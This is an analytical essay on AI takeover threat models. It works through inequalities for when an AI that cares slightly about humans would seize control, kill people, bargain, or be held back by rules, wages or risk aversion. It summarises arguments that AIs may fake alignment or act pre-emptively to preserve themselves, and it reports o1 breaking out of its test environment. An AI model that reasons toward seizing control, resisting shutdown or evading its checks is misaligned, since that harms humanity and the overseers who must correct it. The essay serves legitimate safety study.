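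Levin's objection is strong if the AI's concern can be summed up by w. Suppose a non-lethal takeover lowered the AI's chance of success by one in a million. That would be a thousand times as bad for the AI as losing a billionth of cosmic resources by protecting people later, so any AI willing to accept the first would accept the second. But an AI with a rule against deliberate killing and no rule about side effects would disarm humanity without killing anyone and then boil the oceans, which is the behavior Levin thinks unlikely. A non-lethal takeover might also be the surest way to win, as Greenblatt thinks is often true of human coups, and then even an AI with no concern for people could choose it.

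Levin's other reason for doubt is that people would fight back once they saw that the oceans were about to boil away, which would push the AI towards exterminating them. He expects a superintelligence to kill either almost nobody or almost everyone, and gives only an 8% chance that it would kill between 1% and 99% of the population.

### Would people take the galaxy?

Greenblatt's main evidence that caring in shares is natural comes from humans. He argued that even fairly utilitarian people, who judge actions by the total welfare they produce, probably would not kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy, or kill aliens for their resources when leaving them alone would mean giving up so little. An extra galaxy could support vastly more than eight billion people, so anyone who cared only about total welfare would choose the galaxy.

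Refusing the offer shows that most people are not simply adding up value, but it doesn't establish that they care in fixed shares. They would also refuse if they required some very high fixed amount or followed a rule against murder. Raising the offer would help distinguish these explanations. Someone who cared about humanity at a share of one millionth would refuse one galaxy and accept 20,001. Most people would probably refuse 20,001 as well, and be appalled by the question, which suggests that they refuse mainly because of a rule.

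Another test involves no killing. Suppose a natural disaster is about to wipe out a distant alien species, and humans could prevent it by giving up a galaxy they would otherwise settle. A rule against murder would not require them to help, but a commitment to spend a fixed share of their resources on others would, if the share were large enough to cover a galaxy. People's answers would be better evidence for Greenblatt's kind of caring than their refusal to murder, but they are much harder to guess.

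Some readers rejected even the simpler claim about murder. One commenter applied the argument about the densest possible computers to their own values and concluded that, on reflection, they would most prefer a universe without biological humans. They called this "kind of heretical" but were not convinced it was wrong. In response, Greenblatt asked whether humans in control of the future would really kill aliens, or do something equally bad to them, if the aliens only wanted to keep living on their planet.

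The commenter who had estimated the value of a human life in computation replied with a harder case, a planet of conscious creatures whose conventional morality holds that the best possible future is to build a superintelligence that turns everything into paperclips, including themselves and their children. The children would want other things if they were raised differently. The commenter predicted that a significant faction of humans would demand violent intervention, so human respect for the preferences of others would still endanger weaker beings. Another reader expected humanity to deny aliens a superintelligence of their own and perhaps to scan them into software regardless of their wishes.

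In these cases, humans interfere because they disapprove of how the aliens live or think they know better. The cases suggest that a powerful agent with a real concern for weaker ones might still override their wishes, though they do not undermine Greenblatt's narrower claim that few people would wipe out harmless aliens for a galaxy.

Chimpanzees are a real example of a weaker species living under a stronger one. In another LessWrong exchange, one participant blamed humanity's poor treatment of chimpanzees on limited attention, which forces people to choose what to value, and thought a superintelligence would have room to value much more. The other replied that humans care more about other things and would happily trade away chimpanzee welfare, numbers and self-determination for them. Limited attention may explain why people neglect chimpanzees, but not why they clear forests, which they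 do for the land. That land is worth far more than a billionth of what people own, so the example is weak evidence of how people would treat chimpanzees if protecting them took as small a share of human resources as sparing humans would take of an AI's.

All of this evidence comes from one species. Greenblatt pointed out that humans give some weight to the preferences of other intelligent beings, even though this looks like a very specific thing to care about. Another of his critics replied that this was generalising from one example. The critic argued that minds that developed under different conditions would probably have different desires, and saw no reason to expect an AI to share any particular human value unless someone could explain how the AI would acquire it.

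### Caring 0.1% and spending 0.1%

An AI with a w of a thousandth still might not spend a thousandth of its resources on people. A commenter named Steven made this point in the discussion of *Reducing the probability that AI takeover involves violent conflict seems leveraged*, another of Greenblatt's posts. He argued that an AI that cared about humans at 0.1% would spare them only if it were 99.9% confident that they could not threaten the things it cared about more. It could prove its code secure, guard its hardware with robots and constantly search for weaknesses, and still fall short of that confidence, just as inmates escape from prisons that closely control their surroundings.

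Others in the discussion agreed with Shulman that the AI could simply watch everyone. That may be true of a very advanced AI, but one participant estimated that an AI that had only just taken control might not have enough computing power. If it used all of it to watch 8 billion people, it could read about five tokens, or fragments of words, per person per minute.

Greenblatt agreed with Steven and added that time complicates the relationship further. An AI that cares mostly about the very long run could spend half its resources on human welfare for several months at little loss. Even if this delayed its expansion by six months, it would lose only one part in 10 billion of cosmic resources. An AI with a small w could therefore be generous to people while it was still confined to the solar system, whereas one with a much larger w could kill them because it feared them.

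An AI might also be very slightly motivated to keep humans alive, know that it was, and never get around to it. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt observes that people and organisations almost never do a good job of tiny priorities that need few resources and are unrelated to the rest of their work, partly because getting started takes effort. He considers this kind of neglect plausible but unlikely in an AI, because an AI in the middle of a huge industrial expansion might be better placed than a human organisation to take on one more small task.

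## The argument that control outweighs a modest concern

An AI that never acted on its concern for people would have no more reason to hold back from a takeover than an AI with no such concern. Pessimists argue that even an AI that always acted on its concern would try to take control if the concern was modest. Yudkowsky and Soares reach a similar conclusion on their book's website, where they answer no to the question *Do you see alignment as all-or-nothing?* but add that partial alignment "is still likely to be catastrophic."

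The argument starts from instrumental convergence, as Carlsmith's *Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?* (2021) did. In a later essay, Carlsmith wrote that he had left this idea too vague in some of his earlier work, and that a prediction has to account for all of an AI's options and everything it wants. The simplest version of the argument that still reaches the pessimistic conclusion has six premises.

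1. The AI values resources linearly, so twice as many galaxies are worth twice as much to it, however many it already has.
2. Without a takeover, it would end up with only a tiny share of cosmic resources.
3. Its chance of succeeding is larger than that share.
4. If it tried and failed, it would have nothing, but it would regard this as no worse than simply having no resources.
5. It would give up only a modest share of cosmic resources for the sake of humans.
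6. It chooses by comparing outcomes, and has no rule against seizing control.

The argument also assumes that the attempt to take control harms nobody, that ruling people is compatible with respecting them, and that no commitment to honesty or lawfulness would stop the AI.

### Building the inequality

If all cosmic resources count as 1, an AI that accepts the status quo gets a share s for its own purposes. Humans are also alive and well, which is worth w to the AI, so its total is s + w.

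If the AI takes over and spares people, it keeps 1 − c. Let L be the fraction of human welfare that the AI thinks people lose by living under its rule. L is 0 if it thinks they live as well as before, and 1 if it thinks their lives are no better than death. Their survival is then worth w(1 − L) to the AI, so a successful takeover is worth 1 − c + w(1 − L).

If it tries and fails, it gets nothing for itself, but humans are unharmed, so failure is still worth w. With a chance p of success, the expected value of trying is

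p(1 − c + w(1 − L)) + (1 − p)w = w + p(1 − c − wL).

The AI tries if this is more than s + w. The w on each side cancels, which leaves

p(1 − c − wL) > s.

The AI's concern for people affects this choice only through wL, the loss it expects them to suffer under its rule. The value it places on their survival makes no difference because they would survive whichever option it chose.

Suppose w is 0.001. That is a lot by the standards of this debate, since Greenblatt counts any motivation above a thousandth as large in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. Suppose also that L is 1, and that c and s are both a billionth, or about 20 galaxies each. If the AI has a one in a million chance of winning, the left side of the inequality is

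0.000001 × (1 − 0.000000001 − 0.001) ≈ 0.000000999.

The attempt is worth 999 billionths, about a thousand times as much as the status quo, which is worth one billionth. An AI with no concern for people would value the attempt at 1,000 billionths, so giving humans a weight of one thousandth reduces the incentive to try by a thousandth.

The inequality compares trying now with never trying, so it does not quite predict that an AI would rebel at odds of a million to one. An AI that expected to have a 1% chance next year, and thought it would probably still be running by then, would do far better to wait. Its good behaviour in the meantime would not be evidence that it cared about people. It would have a reason to act on poor odds only if it expected its chances to get worse, for example because its developers were about to replace it.

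### How much concern would be enough

Turning the inequality around, the AI refrains if

wL ≥ 1 − c − s/p.

When the chance of success is much larger than the share on offer, s/p is close to zero, and the AI refrains from taking control only if w and L are both close to 1. In the example above, w would have to be about 0.999. The AI would have to be willing to give up nearly everything it could own for the sake of humans, and it would have to think that its rule would ruin their lives.

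Otherwise, the AI refrains only if s is close to p. The table shows how many galaxies the AI would have to expect under the status quo for it to refrain, assuming 20 billion are within reach and L is 1.

| Chance of success | No concern | w = 0.001 | w = 0.5 | w = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 20,000 | 19,980 | 10,000 | 2,000 |
| 1% | 200 million | 199.8 million | 100 million | 20 million |
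| 50% | 10 billion | 9.99 billion | 5 billion | 1 billion |

The conclusion would therefore hold even if premise 5 were false by ordinary standards. An AI that would give up half the universe for humanity has more than a modest concern, but if it had an even chance of winning, it would still want 5 billion galaxies to refrain from trying to take control.

*Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, makes the same calculation for an AI that doesn't care about people. If the AI values resources linearly and has a 50% chance of taking over, humans would have to offer it more than half the universe to make a deal more attractive than a takeover. The paper gives three reasons why this wouldn't work. More than half the universe would go to the AI's goals, an AI with that much wealth might soon be able to seize the rest, and the AI might not believe the offer. Distrust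 alone could make a deal impossible. If the AI thought there was only a 40% chance that humans would keep their word, a promise of the entire universe would be worth less to it than a 50% chance of taking it.

An AI that has taken control spares people if their lives under its rule are worth more to it than the resources it gives up by sparing them, which means w(1 − L) > c. If L is exactly 1, as in the worked example, the AI thinks people are no better off alive under its rule than dead, so it has no reason to spare them. The example mistakenly included c, which slightly understated the AI's incentive to take over.

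With a less extreme L, the range is very wide. Suppose the AI thinks people would lose half their welfare under its rule, and c is a billionth. It would spare them if w were more than two billionths. It would still attempt a takeover with any w up to 1, unless its share under the status quo were at least half its chance of success. Apart from AIs at the two extremes, every AI that cares about humans would take control and then let them live.

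A takeover would be little help in telling whether an AI cared about humans, because an AI with a w of 0.5 would take over just as an AI with a w of zero would. One reader of Greenblatt's notes thought that getting an AI to care about humans for their own sake would require many things to go right, and that if developers managed it, there would be no takeover. On this view, a takeover would be strong evidence that the AI didn't care. The reader may still be right that training rarely produces even a small concern of the right kind, but that has to be argued from how training works.

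### Why being able to be kind makes matters worse

An AI can partly choose L, because it can choose how it would treat people after winning. Suppose that giving people a billionth of cosmic resources, on top of what it gives up to keep them alive, would raise their welfare under the AI's rule from half of its earlier level to nine tenths. With a w of 0.001, the AI would value this improvement at 0.0004, which is 400,000 times as much as it would give up. It would certainly do this, and it would know that before the takeover.

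A lower L hardly matters for an AI with a small concern, since even an L of 1 reduced its incentive by only a thousandth. It matters more for the AIs that were closest to refraining. Suppose w is 0.9, the chance of success is 50%, and the status quo gives the AI 6% of cosmic resources. If L is 1, trying is worth 0.5 × 0.1 = 5%, so the AI accepts the status quo. If it expects to rule generously, making L only 0.1, trying is worth 0.5 × 0.91 = 45.5%, so it attempts a takeover.

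L could even be negative. An AI might think that humans govern themselves badly and would be healthier, safer and happier if it were in charge. Its concern for them would then be a reason to take control. Humans might disagree, but L is the AI's estimate of what they would lose.

### Dread of failure and dislike of the means

Carlsmith's framework for thinking about an AI's incentives can be used to test premises 2, 4 and 6, each of which assumes that some quantity is zero or close to it. He compares the AI's best "rogue" option, its best plan for gaining power against human wishes, with its best non-rogue option. How the AI compares them depends on its chance of succeeding if it goes rogue and on how it evaluates the power it would get, what it would have to do to get it, what would happen if it failed, and the non-rogue option.

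His example is an employee who could steal from her company by hacking into the payment system. She has an even chance of getting away with about $10 million, but she would have to lie and steal, then live on the run under a new identity. Her decision depends partly on how much she likes her present job. Being slightly fond of the company's owners will rarely settle it. Most people in her position are held back by fear of prison, an aversion to stealing, or a life they would rather keep.

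We can add the missing factors to the inequality. Let i be how much the AI dislikes what it would have to do in a successful takeover, and let f be how much worse it finds failure than simply having nothing, both measured as shares of cosmic resources. It then tries if

p(1 − c − wL − i) − (1 − p)f > s.

In the worked example, if the AI has a one-in-a-million chance of success, it is deterred if failure would be about a millionth as bad for it as owning the whole universe would be good. At a 50% chance, failure would have to be about as bad as owning the universe would be good, and at 90%, nine times as bad. Fear of failure can therefore deter an AI from attempts that are very unlikely to succeed, but does little once success is more likely than failure.

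It is also unclear why an AI that valued resources linearly would fear failure. Carlsmith's earlier essay, *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking*, considers an AI that wants to make a single paperclip and could take over the world to check that it had made it. If the attempt had even a 1% chance of getting the paperclip destroyed, takeover would look much less attractive, because the AI already has nearly everything it wants. The prime-hunting AI, by contrast, has little to lose because it has almost none of what it wants.

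The alternatives to takeover might be better than premise 2 assumes. A commenter under the same essay guessed that a misaligned AI would value its best peaceful alternative at close to zero, because its values would hardly overlap with human values and humans would fail to commit to sharing power. Suppose instead that the AI values a star used by humans at a hundredth of a star it uses itself. A universe settled by humans would then be worth 0.01 to it. But it would get that 0.01 whether it never tried or tried and failed, so the 0.01 cancels out, as w did. The overlap only reduces its gain from winning by 1%. To deter the AI, the status quo has to include something it would lose in a failed attempt, such as wages, continued operation, or the freedom to work on its own projects.

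Pessimists reply to Carlsmith that the factors he adds matter less as the AI becomes more powerful. Much of the older literature imagines a superintelligent AI with what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate the world completely. Carlsmith agrees that the calculation is much simpler for an AI that could take over very easily and in many ways. Such an AI is so unlikely to fail that its dread of failure makes little difference, and it can probably find a route to power that it doesn't mind taking. It then needs only to prefer control to its best alternative, even slightly.

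Carlsmith thinks it is "disturbingly plausible" that the first superintelligent AI would have such an advantage if progress were extremely fast, but he does not consider it obvious. Many slightly weaker AIs would already exist, and some of them would have spent a long time improving security and looking for ways it might escape. It might also have competitors that were nearly as powerful. Carlsmith's objection is therefore strongest for AIs that have a real but uncertain chance of winning. For those AIs, the factors he adds could easily determine the choice, whereas a small concern for humans would do so only when the two options were already almost equal.

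### Bargaining instead of fighting

Matthew Barnett, who works at the AI startup Mechanize, disputes premises 2 and 3. He argues that violence is a wasteful and risky way to get resources, since other AIs would have their own reasons to resist a takeover, and that an AI could become extremely rich by selling its labour lawfully. In *Consider granting AIs freedom*, from December 2024, he argues that AIs without legal freedoms are at the mercy of whoever controls them, which gives them an incentive to pretend to be aligned and may lead them to act pre-emptively just to protect their own existence. He thinks they would have more to gain from cooperating if they could pursue their goals within a legal system that protected them.

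A simple bargaining model supports much of this. Suppose the AI and humanity could fight over everything, each with an even chance of winning, and that fighting would destroy a tenth of the resources. On average, each side would get 45% by fighting, so both would prefer any division that gave each of them more than that. Whenever fighting destroys anything, there is a division that both sides prefer to fighting, even if the AI doesn't care about humans at all.

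However, the AI's share in this model depends on its strength. If it had a 99% chance of winning, it would get 89.1% on average by fighting, and humans would get 0.9%. Any peaceful deal would leave humans with at most 10.9%, and if the AI could win without destroying much, they would get little more than 1%. Humans might accept this readily, because few people have plans for billions of galaxies, but they would still be agreeing to give up almost all of the future.

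The AI's modest concern for humans has little effect on the terms of a deal. With even odds, w at 0.001 and L at 1, the AI would settle for 44.95% of the galaxies instead of 45%. The difference is 10 million galaxies, which is large in absolute terms but would rarely decide whether the two sides reached a deal.

The two sides may fail to find a deal even when one exists. In *Will AI and humanity go to war?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein applies the standard explanations of war between states to AI and argues that two kinds of bargaining failure are especially likely. One results from poor information, since AI capabilities are hard to measure and AI systems are hard to interpret. If humans in the even-odds example thought the AI had only a 1% chance of winning, they would offer it at most 10.9%, but it would insist on 45%.

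The other is a failure of commitment. An AI that is weak now and expects to be strong later can promise to respect a division of resources, but humans have little reason to believe it will keep the promise once it could easily take more. Humans could break their promises too, by shutting the AI down or retraining it. Legal rights like those Barnett proposes would help if the AI expected humans to keep respecting them.

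Barnett also doubts that one AI would control everything, or that AIs would unite against humans. This may be the most damaging part of his objection, because it reduces the value of winning. Suppose a thousand AIs with different goals have to join forces to take over, and each would get a thousandth of cosmic resources. For one of them, the inequality is now roughly

p(0.001 − wL) > s.

If w is 0.001 and L is 1, the bracket is zero, and the AI has no incentive to join. Its concern for humans is trivial next to the whole universe but as large as its share of the winnings. This holds only if the AI would give up a thousandth of all cosmic resources for people, however little it owned itself. If it would give up only a thousandth of its own share, the bracket is 0.000999, and the concern is as weak as before. Even an AI with the stronger concern would join if it thought the other 999 would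 succeed without it, since staying out would not help anyone. Its concern would matter only if its refusal, or its decision to warn humans, could make the takeover fail.

### Short time horizons

One objection to premise 1 is that distant resources have no value to an AI that cares only about what happens this year. Carlsmith gives the example of an AI with ten minutes to finish a coding task. Hacking into more computers might help, but it wouldn't have time. He sees no strong commercial reason to build AIs that care about the unlimited future, and he thinks many useful tasks have fairly short horizons.

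Suppose an AI cares only about how much computing it can devote to primes over the next year. The status quo would give it 1% of the world's computers. A takeover would occupy it for six months, after which it would have all the computers for the other six. If a year's use of all the world's computers counts as 1, success is worth 0.5 and the status quo is worth 0.01, so a takeover is worthwhile for the AI only if its chance of success is above 2%. An AI that could claim the whole universe would need a chance of little more than one in a billion.

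A modest concern also has more effect here. If the AI would give up a month of the world's computing for humans, and L is 1, winning is worth a sixth less to it. If it would give up six months' worth, it would not attempt a takeover, however likely it was to succeed. Either concern would be negligible compared with the resources of the universe.

Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, shows that an AI could have a strong incentive to confront humans even if it has no interest in cosmic resources. In his model, the AI earns the same reward r at every step while it runs, and values each step's reward at γ times the one before. If it cooperates, humans shut it down with some probability h at each step, so its future is worth r / (1 − γ(1 − h)). If it confronts them, it loses that step's reward and takes a one-time penalty C, but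 can never be shut down, so its future is worth γr / (1 − γ) − C.

With γ at 0.99 and a 1% chance of shutdown at each step, cooperating is worth about 50 rewards and confronting is worth 99 minus C, so the AI confronts humans unless C is more than about 49 rewards. But if γ is 0.9, cooperating is worth 9.2 rewards and confronting is worth at most 9, so the AI cooperates even if C is zero.

Saklakov gives a misaligned AI no aversion to harming people and an aligned AI an effectively infinite one, so his model leaves out the AI that cares a little. Its concern for people can easily be added as an extra penalty for confrontation. To hold back the more patient AI, that penalty would have to be about 49 rewards, nearly as much as the AI expects to get by cooperating. The model also assumes that confrontation always succeeds. If a failed attempt left the AI with nothing, the patient AI would need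 a better than 51% chance of success, even if C were zero. This AI is much more cautious than one that wants the universe, because cooperating already gets it half of what it could hope for.

Developers may not get the short horizons they want, which weakens the objection. Carlsmith notes that some tasks require AIs to plan years ahead, such as managing a retirement portfolio or helping a company grow. An AI might also acquire an unlimited horizon by accident, for instance if it interprets "harmlessness" to include minimising harm in the distant future. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith accepts that even minor flaws could matter a great deal in AIs that pursue long-term outcomes as hard as they can, but argues that developers do not need to build such AIs.

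A small long-term motive would not always be dangerous. Suppose an AI values control of the whole universe only a millionth as much as doing this year's work well, and that it could still do the work after a successful takeover but not after a failed one. It would attempt a takeover only if its chance of failure were below about one in a million. But if it were that sure of winning, the small motive would be enough.

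### Rules against taking control

Premise 6 rules out an AI that refuses to seize power whatever the consequences, and the inequality gives no reason to expect a takeover from such an AI. In *Human takeover might be worse than AI takeover*, the researcher Tom Davidson argues that whether someone seizes power depends mostly on their drive to cooperate and to respect other people's property and freedom, and only somewhat on their long-term goals. "All consequentialists want to take over!" he writes, meaning agents that judge actions only by their outcomes. Davidson agrees with the pessimists about AIs that satisfy premise 6, but his point suggests that developers could prevent takeovers by giving AIs a different kind of motive instead of a larger w.

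The rule would have to be very firm. If the AI treats breaking it as a drawback to weigh against the benefits, the size of that drawback is the i in the extended inequality. At even odds, i would have to be close to 1, so the rule would have to matter to the AI almost as much as the whole universe. A rule that it would break for a thousand galaxies would make almost no difference. A rule that kept the AI from considering seizing power at all would work at any odds, even if the AI didn't care about people's welfare.

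The rule would also have to cover the right acts. Carlsmith points out that an AI with a rule against doing something itself might design a second AI without that rule. The more routes to power an AI has, the more likely one of them falls outside its rules. If it could take over only by hacking into data centres and deceiving its operators, developers would have a short list of acts to train it against, and even imprecise training might be enough.

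## How the value of control depends on diminishing returns

The inequality that makes a modest concern for humans look so weak assumes that value grows in proportion to resources, which isn't true of many goals. Someone who wants a comfortable house gains a lot from their first million dollars and hardly anything from their hundredth. An AI could likewise have goals that it can nearly fulfil with a small amount of resources.

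Let v(s) be the value to the AI of having a share s of cosmic resources for its own purposes, scaled so that v(0) = 0 and v(1) = 1. If value is linear, v(s) = s. If returns diminish, v rises steeply at first and then flattens, so a small share can be worth a lot. Value is bounded if no amount of resources, even in a larger universe, could raise it above some ceiling.

From here on, w, the weight on humans, is a share of value instead of a share of resources. The two are equal for a linear AI but generally differ. An AI with a w of 0.1 values having humans alive and well a tenth as much as owning everything.

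If we leave out c, which is too small to matter here, the same steps as before show that the AI tries to take control if

p(1 − wL) > v(s),

where p is its chance of success and L is the fraction of human welfare it thinks people would lose under its rule.

Suppose the status quo already gives the AI 90% of what it could ever want, so v(s) is 0.9. Suppose also that it has a 95% chance of winning and that L is 1. With no concern for people, it compares 0.95 with 0.9 and takes control. With a w of 0.1, it compares 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855 with 0.9 and refrains. It refrains whenever w is above about 0.053. A linear AI with the same chance of winning and a billionth of the universe under the status quo would need a w of 0.999999999 to refrain.

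The concern matters more here because the AI has so little to gain. The attempt is worth only 0.05 more to it than the status quo, so its concern has to outweigh only 0.05 rather than nearly the whole value of the universe. With w above 0.1, it would refrain even if it were certain to win.

A w of 0.1 is modest in value but could correspond to almost the entire universe in resources. If this AI had taken control, it would be willing to give up everything beyond the share s to save humanity, because the extra resources are worth only 0.1 to it.

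If the AI planned to govern generously and put L at 0.1, it would need a w of about 0.53 to hold back.

### How fast returns have to diminish

Diminishing returns do little to deter an AI from taking control unless they are steep. Suppose an AI's value grows with the square root of its resources, so it needs four times as much to be twice as satisfied. A billionth of the universe is worth about 0.00003 times as much to this AI as the whole universe, so it would still rebel with a one in 30,000 chance of success.

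If value is instead logarithmic, every tenfold increase in the number of stars, starting from one, adds the same amount. Ord's lower estimate of 10²¹ stars represents 21 tenfold increases. A billionth of that total is 10¹² stars, or 12 tenfold increases, so it gives the AI 12/21 of the full value, about 0.57.

The table compares four AIs that each expect a billionth of the universe under the status quo. The middle column also shows the chance of success above which each AI would rebel if it did not care about people at all.

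| How the AI values resources | Value of a billionth of the universe | w needed to hold it back at a 60% chance of success, if L is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.000000001 | 0.999999998 |
| Square root | 0.00003 | 0.99995 |
| Logarithmic, starting from one star | 0.57 | 0.05 |
| Bounded and nearly satisfied | 0.99 | none, since it refrains anyway |

A small concern for humans changes the decision only for the logarithmic AI. The first two AIs value control far too much for the concern to matter, and the last has no reason to gamble even without it.

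The result for the logarithmic AI also depends on the offer and on where its returns begin to diminish. If humans offered it one star, it would get 1.4% of the full value, and its w would have to be about 0.98. If its returns began to diminish at a billionth of a star instead of a whole one, a single star would cover nine of the 30 tenfold steps and give it 30% of the full value.

### Paying an AI that would rather have a sure wage

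In *Risk-Averse AIs*, the philosophers Elliott Thornley and Will MacAskill set out Forethought's proposal to train AIs to have steeply diminishing returns to resources, so that they would cooperate for far less than half of the universe. An AI that valued resources linearly would want half if it had an even chance of taking control. Thornley and MacAskill want AIs that would prefer a certain $40 to a 50% chance of $100. An AI with diminishing returns makes choices like this because the second $50 is worth less to it than the first.

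They suggest a bounded function:

u = 1 − e^(−0.01x),

where x is the AI's wealth in dollars, including the present value of payments it expects later. Having $100 is worth 0.63, $1,000 is worth 0.99995, and the entire universe is worth 1. The ceiling matters because an AI without one could always find some prize large enough to justify a gamble, however small its chance of winning.

Suppose the AI thinks it has a 50% chance of taking over and would have nothing if it failed. It also thinks there is only a 51% chance that humans would keep a promise to pay it x dollars. Rebelling is worth 0.5, and cooperating is worth 0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)). Cooperating is better if e^(−0.01x) is less than 1/51, which happens when x is more than 100 × ln 51, or about $393. Forethought rounds this up to $394.

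If the AI values future money 10% less for each year it has to wait, that is a wage of about 10 cents a day. For an AI that writes 100 tokens a second, this is 1.2 cents per million tokens, roughly 0.1% of what the leading companies charged for their best models in 2026. Thornley and MacAskill recommend paying tens to thousands of times more, in case developers have misjudged the AI's attitude to risk or its trust in them.

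The exact function matters less than one might expect. An AI with a risk-aversion coefficient of 0.000001 instead of 0.01 would be almost risk-neutral about gambles of around $1,000, and humans would have to offer it $3.94 million, or about $1,000 a day. A powerful AI's work might easily be worth that much. An AI with a much higher coefficient would be dangerous for a different reason: it would rather steal $10 with near certainty than wait for a larger payment that might not come.

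If q is the AI's estimate of the chance that humans will pay, the necessary offer is

x = 100 × ln(q / (q − p)).

An offer of $81 is enough when q is 90% and p is 50%, and the required offer rises to $460 when q is 99% and p is 98%. The required offer stays small until p reaches q, and after that no offer is large enough. Thornley and MacAskill acknowledge that payment therefore fails for an AI that is nearly certain of winning.

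Their AI cares only about paperclips. If it also had a small concern for people, it would accept deals that it would otherwise refuse. Suppose p is 52% and q is 51%, so that no payment could win over an AI without that concern. If w is 0.05 and L is 1, rebelling is worth 0.52 × 0.95 = 0.494, and an offer of about $346 is enough. An AI that was 99.9% sure of winning and 99% sure of payment would need a w of just under 1%. Payment and a slight concern for people could together restrain a bounded AI at odds where neither would be enough alone. But if the AI expected to rule kindly and put L at 0.1, its w would have to be ten times larger for the same effect.

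On extremely powerful AIs, Thornley and MacAskill reply that weaker ones will come first, perhaps as earlier versions of the same AI during training. Those AIs would have reason to suspect that an apparent chance to seize power was a test. Humans could pay them to reveal any misalignment and to help align their successors.

A reader of Forethought's newsletter objected that this removes warning shots, because the AIs would rebel only once nobody could stop them. MacAskill replied that an AI that offered compelling evidence of its misalignment in exchange for payment would serve as a similar warning without the damage. This seems right for researchers who can examine the AI, but a failed coup would probably alarm governments more than a paid confession.

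### Fear of catastrophe

The function Forethought recommends levels off for large gains but falls steeply for losses. An AI that applied it to its goals would value a loss equivalent to $2,000 at about −485 million, while everything it could gain would be worth at most 1. It might want to take control simply to rule out disasters.

Thornley and MacAskill reply that the AI would care almost as much about softening a disaster as about preventing it. Suppose there is a 20% chance of a disaster that a successful takeover would prevent and that the AI could soften by spending its $394. If it rebels at even odds, it faces a 10% chance of the full disaster. If it cooperates, it faces a 9.8% chance of the full disaster and a 10.2% chance of a softened one about a fiftieth as bad, which makes cooperating slightly better.

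They similarly argue that an AI in control of the world would be less exposed to unpredictable events than one that lived on a wage, which gives it a reason to rebel. In their example, humans could cancel out this reason by paying it enough to make another 0.23 paperclips.

The reply about disasters works for an AI that makes paperclips, because it can always make a few more. The reply is less convincing if the disaster the AI fears is human extinction. Having $394 would not make extinction any less bad, so an AI that dreaded it might take control to protect people.

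Thornley and MacAskill see a related danger in an AI that cares only about human welfare and is averse to risk in the same way. It might refuse an instruction that would almost certainly help people because of a tiny risk of a hellish future, or even try to wipe out humanity to guard against something worse. They advise companies not to combine this kind of risk aversion with an unconstrained goal of maximising welfare. A small concern for people could be harmful if it were mainly an aversion to the worst outcomes.

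### Satisfying preferences that need little

Bostrom calls values resource-satiable if a small share of the available resources could satisfy them almost completely. An AI could have such values without special training in risk aversion, and developers might then only need to find out what it wanted.

Alex Mallen argues for doing this in Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* (2026). For example, training might leave an AI wanting a high score for its work. Developers could give it that score, and even carry out the training step that would normally follow, without using the retrained model. Mallen compares such wants to hunger. Most people would lie or steal if they had no other way to eat, so stable societies try to make sure they don't have to.

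He suggests finding the right reward by experiment. Developers would offer the AI a choice between a guaranteed reward and a 99% chance of whatever inexpensive thing it wanted most, and adjust the guaranteed reward until the AI was roughly indifferent. While deployed, the AI would receive that reward as long as nobody caught it undermining its developers. If it had no other unintended preferences, it would attempt a takeover only if its chance of success were above 0.99 times the chance that the developers would keep providing the reward.

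Mallen tried a version of this on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which mostly denied having preferences of its own. In one of two conversations it reluctantly chose a guaranteed donation to charity, and in the other it declined to choose. Mallen was unsure how far to believe the model, since it might think its developers would be displeased if it admitted to such preferences.

He thinks the plan could fail if the AI has other wants that are hard to satisfy, is confident that it could win, or doesn't believe that the developers would pay. Some wants are also harder to satisfy than they sound. For example, an AI that wanted high scores only because they would give it lasting influence over later models would not be content with a score that had no effect.

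A satisfied AI might also stop trying. Mallen thinks a little further training might fix this but could also teach the AI to want more. He is more hopeful about AIs that already want to help but have unintended wants that distract them. Meeting those wants could improve their work on safety research, which humans find hard to check.

### Whether an easygoing AI would stay easygoing

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky argues that plans like these misjudge the kind of AI that companies will build. If an OpenAI model escaped into the woods with one solar panel and bothered nobody, he writes, OpenAI would call it a failure and build another. Many people stop working once they are comfortable, but some, like Elon Musk, keep going.

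A risk-averse AI that worked for a wage would not be a commercial failure, so its developer would have less reason to replace it. But the argument still applies to an industry with several developers, because one company's contented AI would not stop another company from training an AI that wanted galaxies.

Yudkowsky also argues that training on hard problems selects for persistence. In a 2024 security test, OpenAI's o1 model was asked to break into a program, but the program had failed to start. The model found an unintended way into the system running the test, started its own copy of the program and made it print the answer. Nobody had trained o1 specifically to do this. Yudkowsky thinks this behavior came from rewarding o1 for solving hard problems, and that companies hoping to cure cancer will keep rewarding persistence.

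Thornley and MacAskill distinguish persistence from appetite for risk. They think an AI's utility function describes which gambles it would choose and implies nothing about how hard it would work. They point to hedge fund traders, who are mostly cautious with their own money but nearly risk-neutral with the fund's, because their bonuses reward them for taking those risks.

Yudkowsky's own example of the chess program Stockfish supports this distinction. He says that Stockfish fights for every pawn, and that a version willing to let a few pawns go would be no simpler to build. Stockfish's goal is bounded, since it gains nothing by winning with more pieces left, but it is relentless because it tries to make winning as likely as possible. An AI with a bounded goal could be just as relentless about making sure it gets its wage, and it would try to take control of the world if that were the surest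 way.

In a more technical argument, Yudkowsky says that an agent that settles for any good enough result has no objection to building a second agent that wants as much as possible, since that would also give a good enough result. He compares this to a lazy person building tireless servants, which might be the laziest thing that person could do.

Thornley and MacAskill's AI picks the best option available, not just any acceptable one. Suppose it has a 99% chance of receiving $394, which makes its position worth 0.97. If it built a successor that had a 90% chance of seizing the universe and would share the proceeds, its position would be worth at most 0.9, so it would decide against this. It would go ahead if the successor had a 99.9% chance. Even close to its ceiling, it slightly prefers more to less, so it would not object to conquest without risk.

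An intelligent AI might also decide that its caution was foolish, because it prefers a 51% chance of $394 to a 50% chance of the universe. Forethought argues that nothing would force it to change this preference. The preference looks odd but is consistent, so nobody could exploit it with a money pump, a series of trades that an agent accepts one by one and that leave it certain to be worse off.

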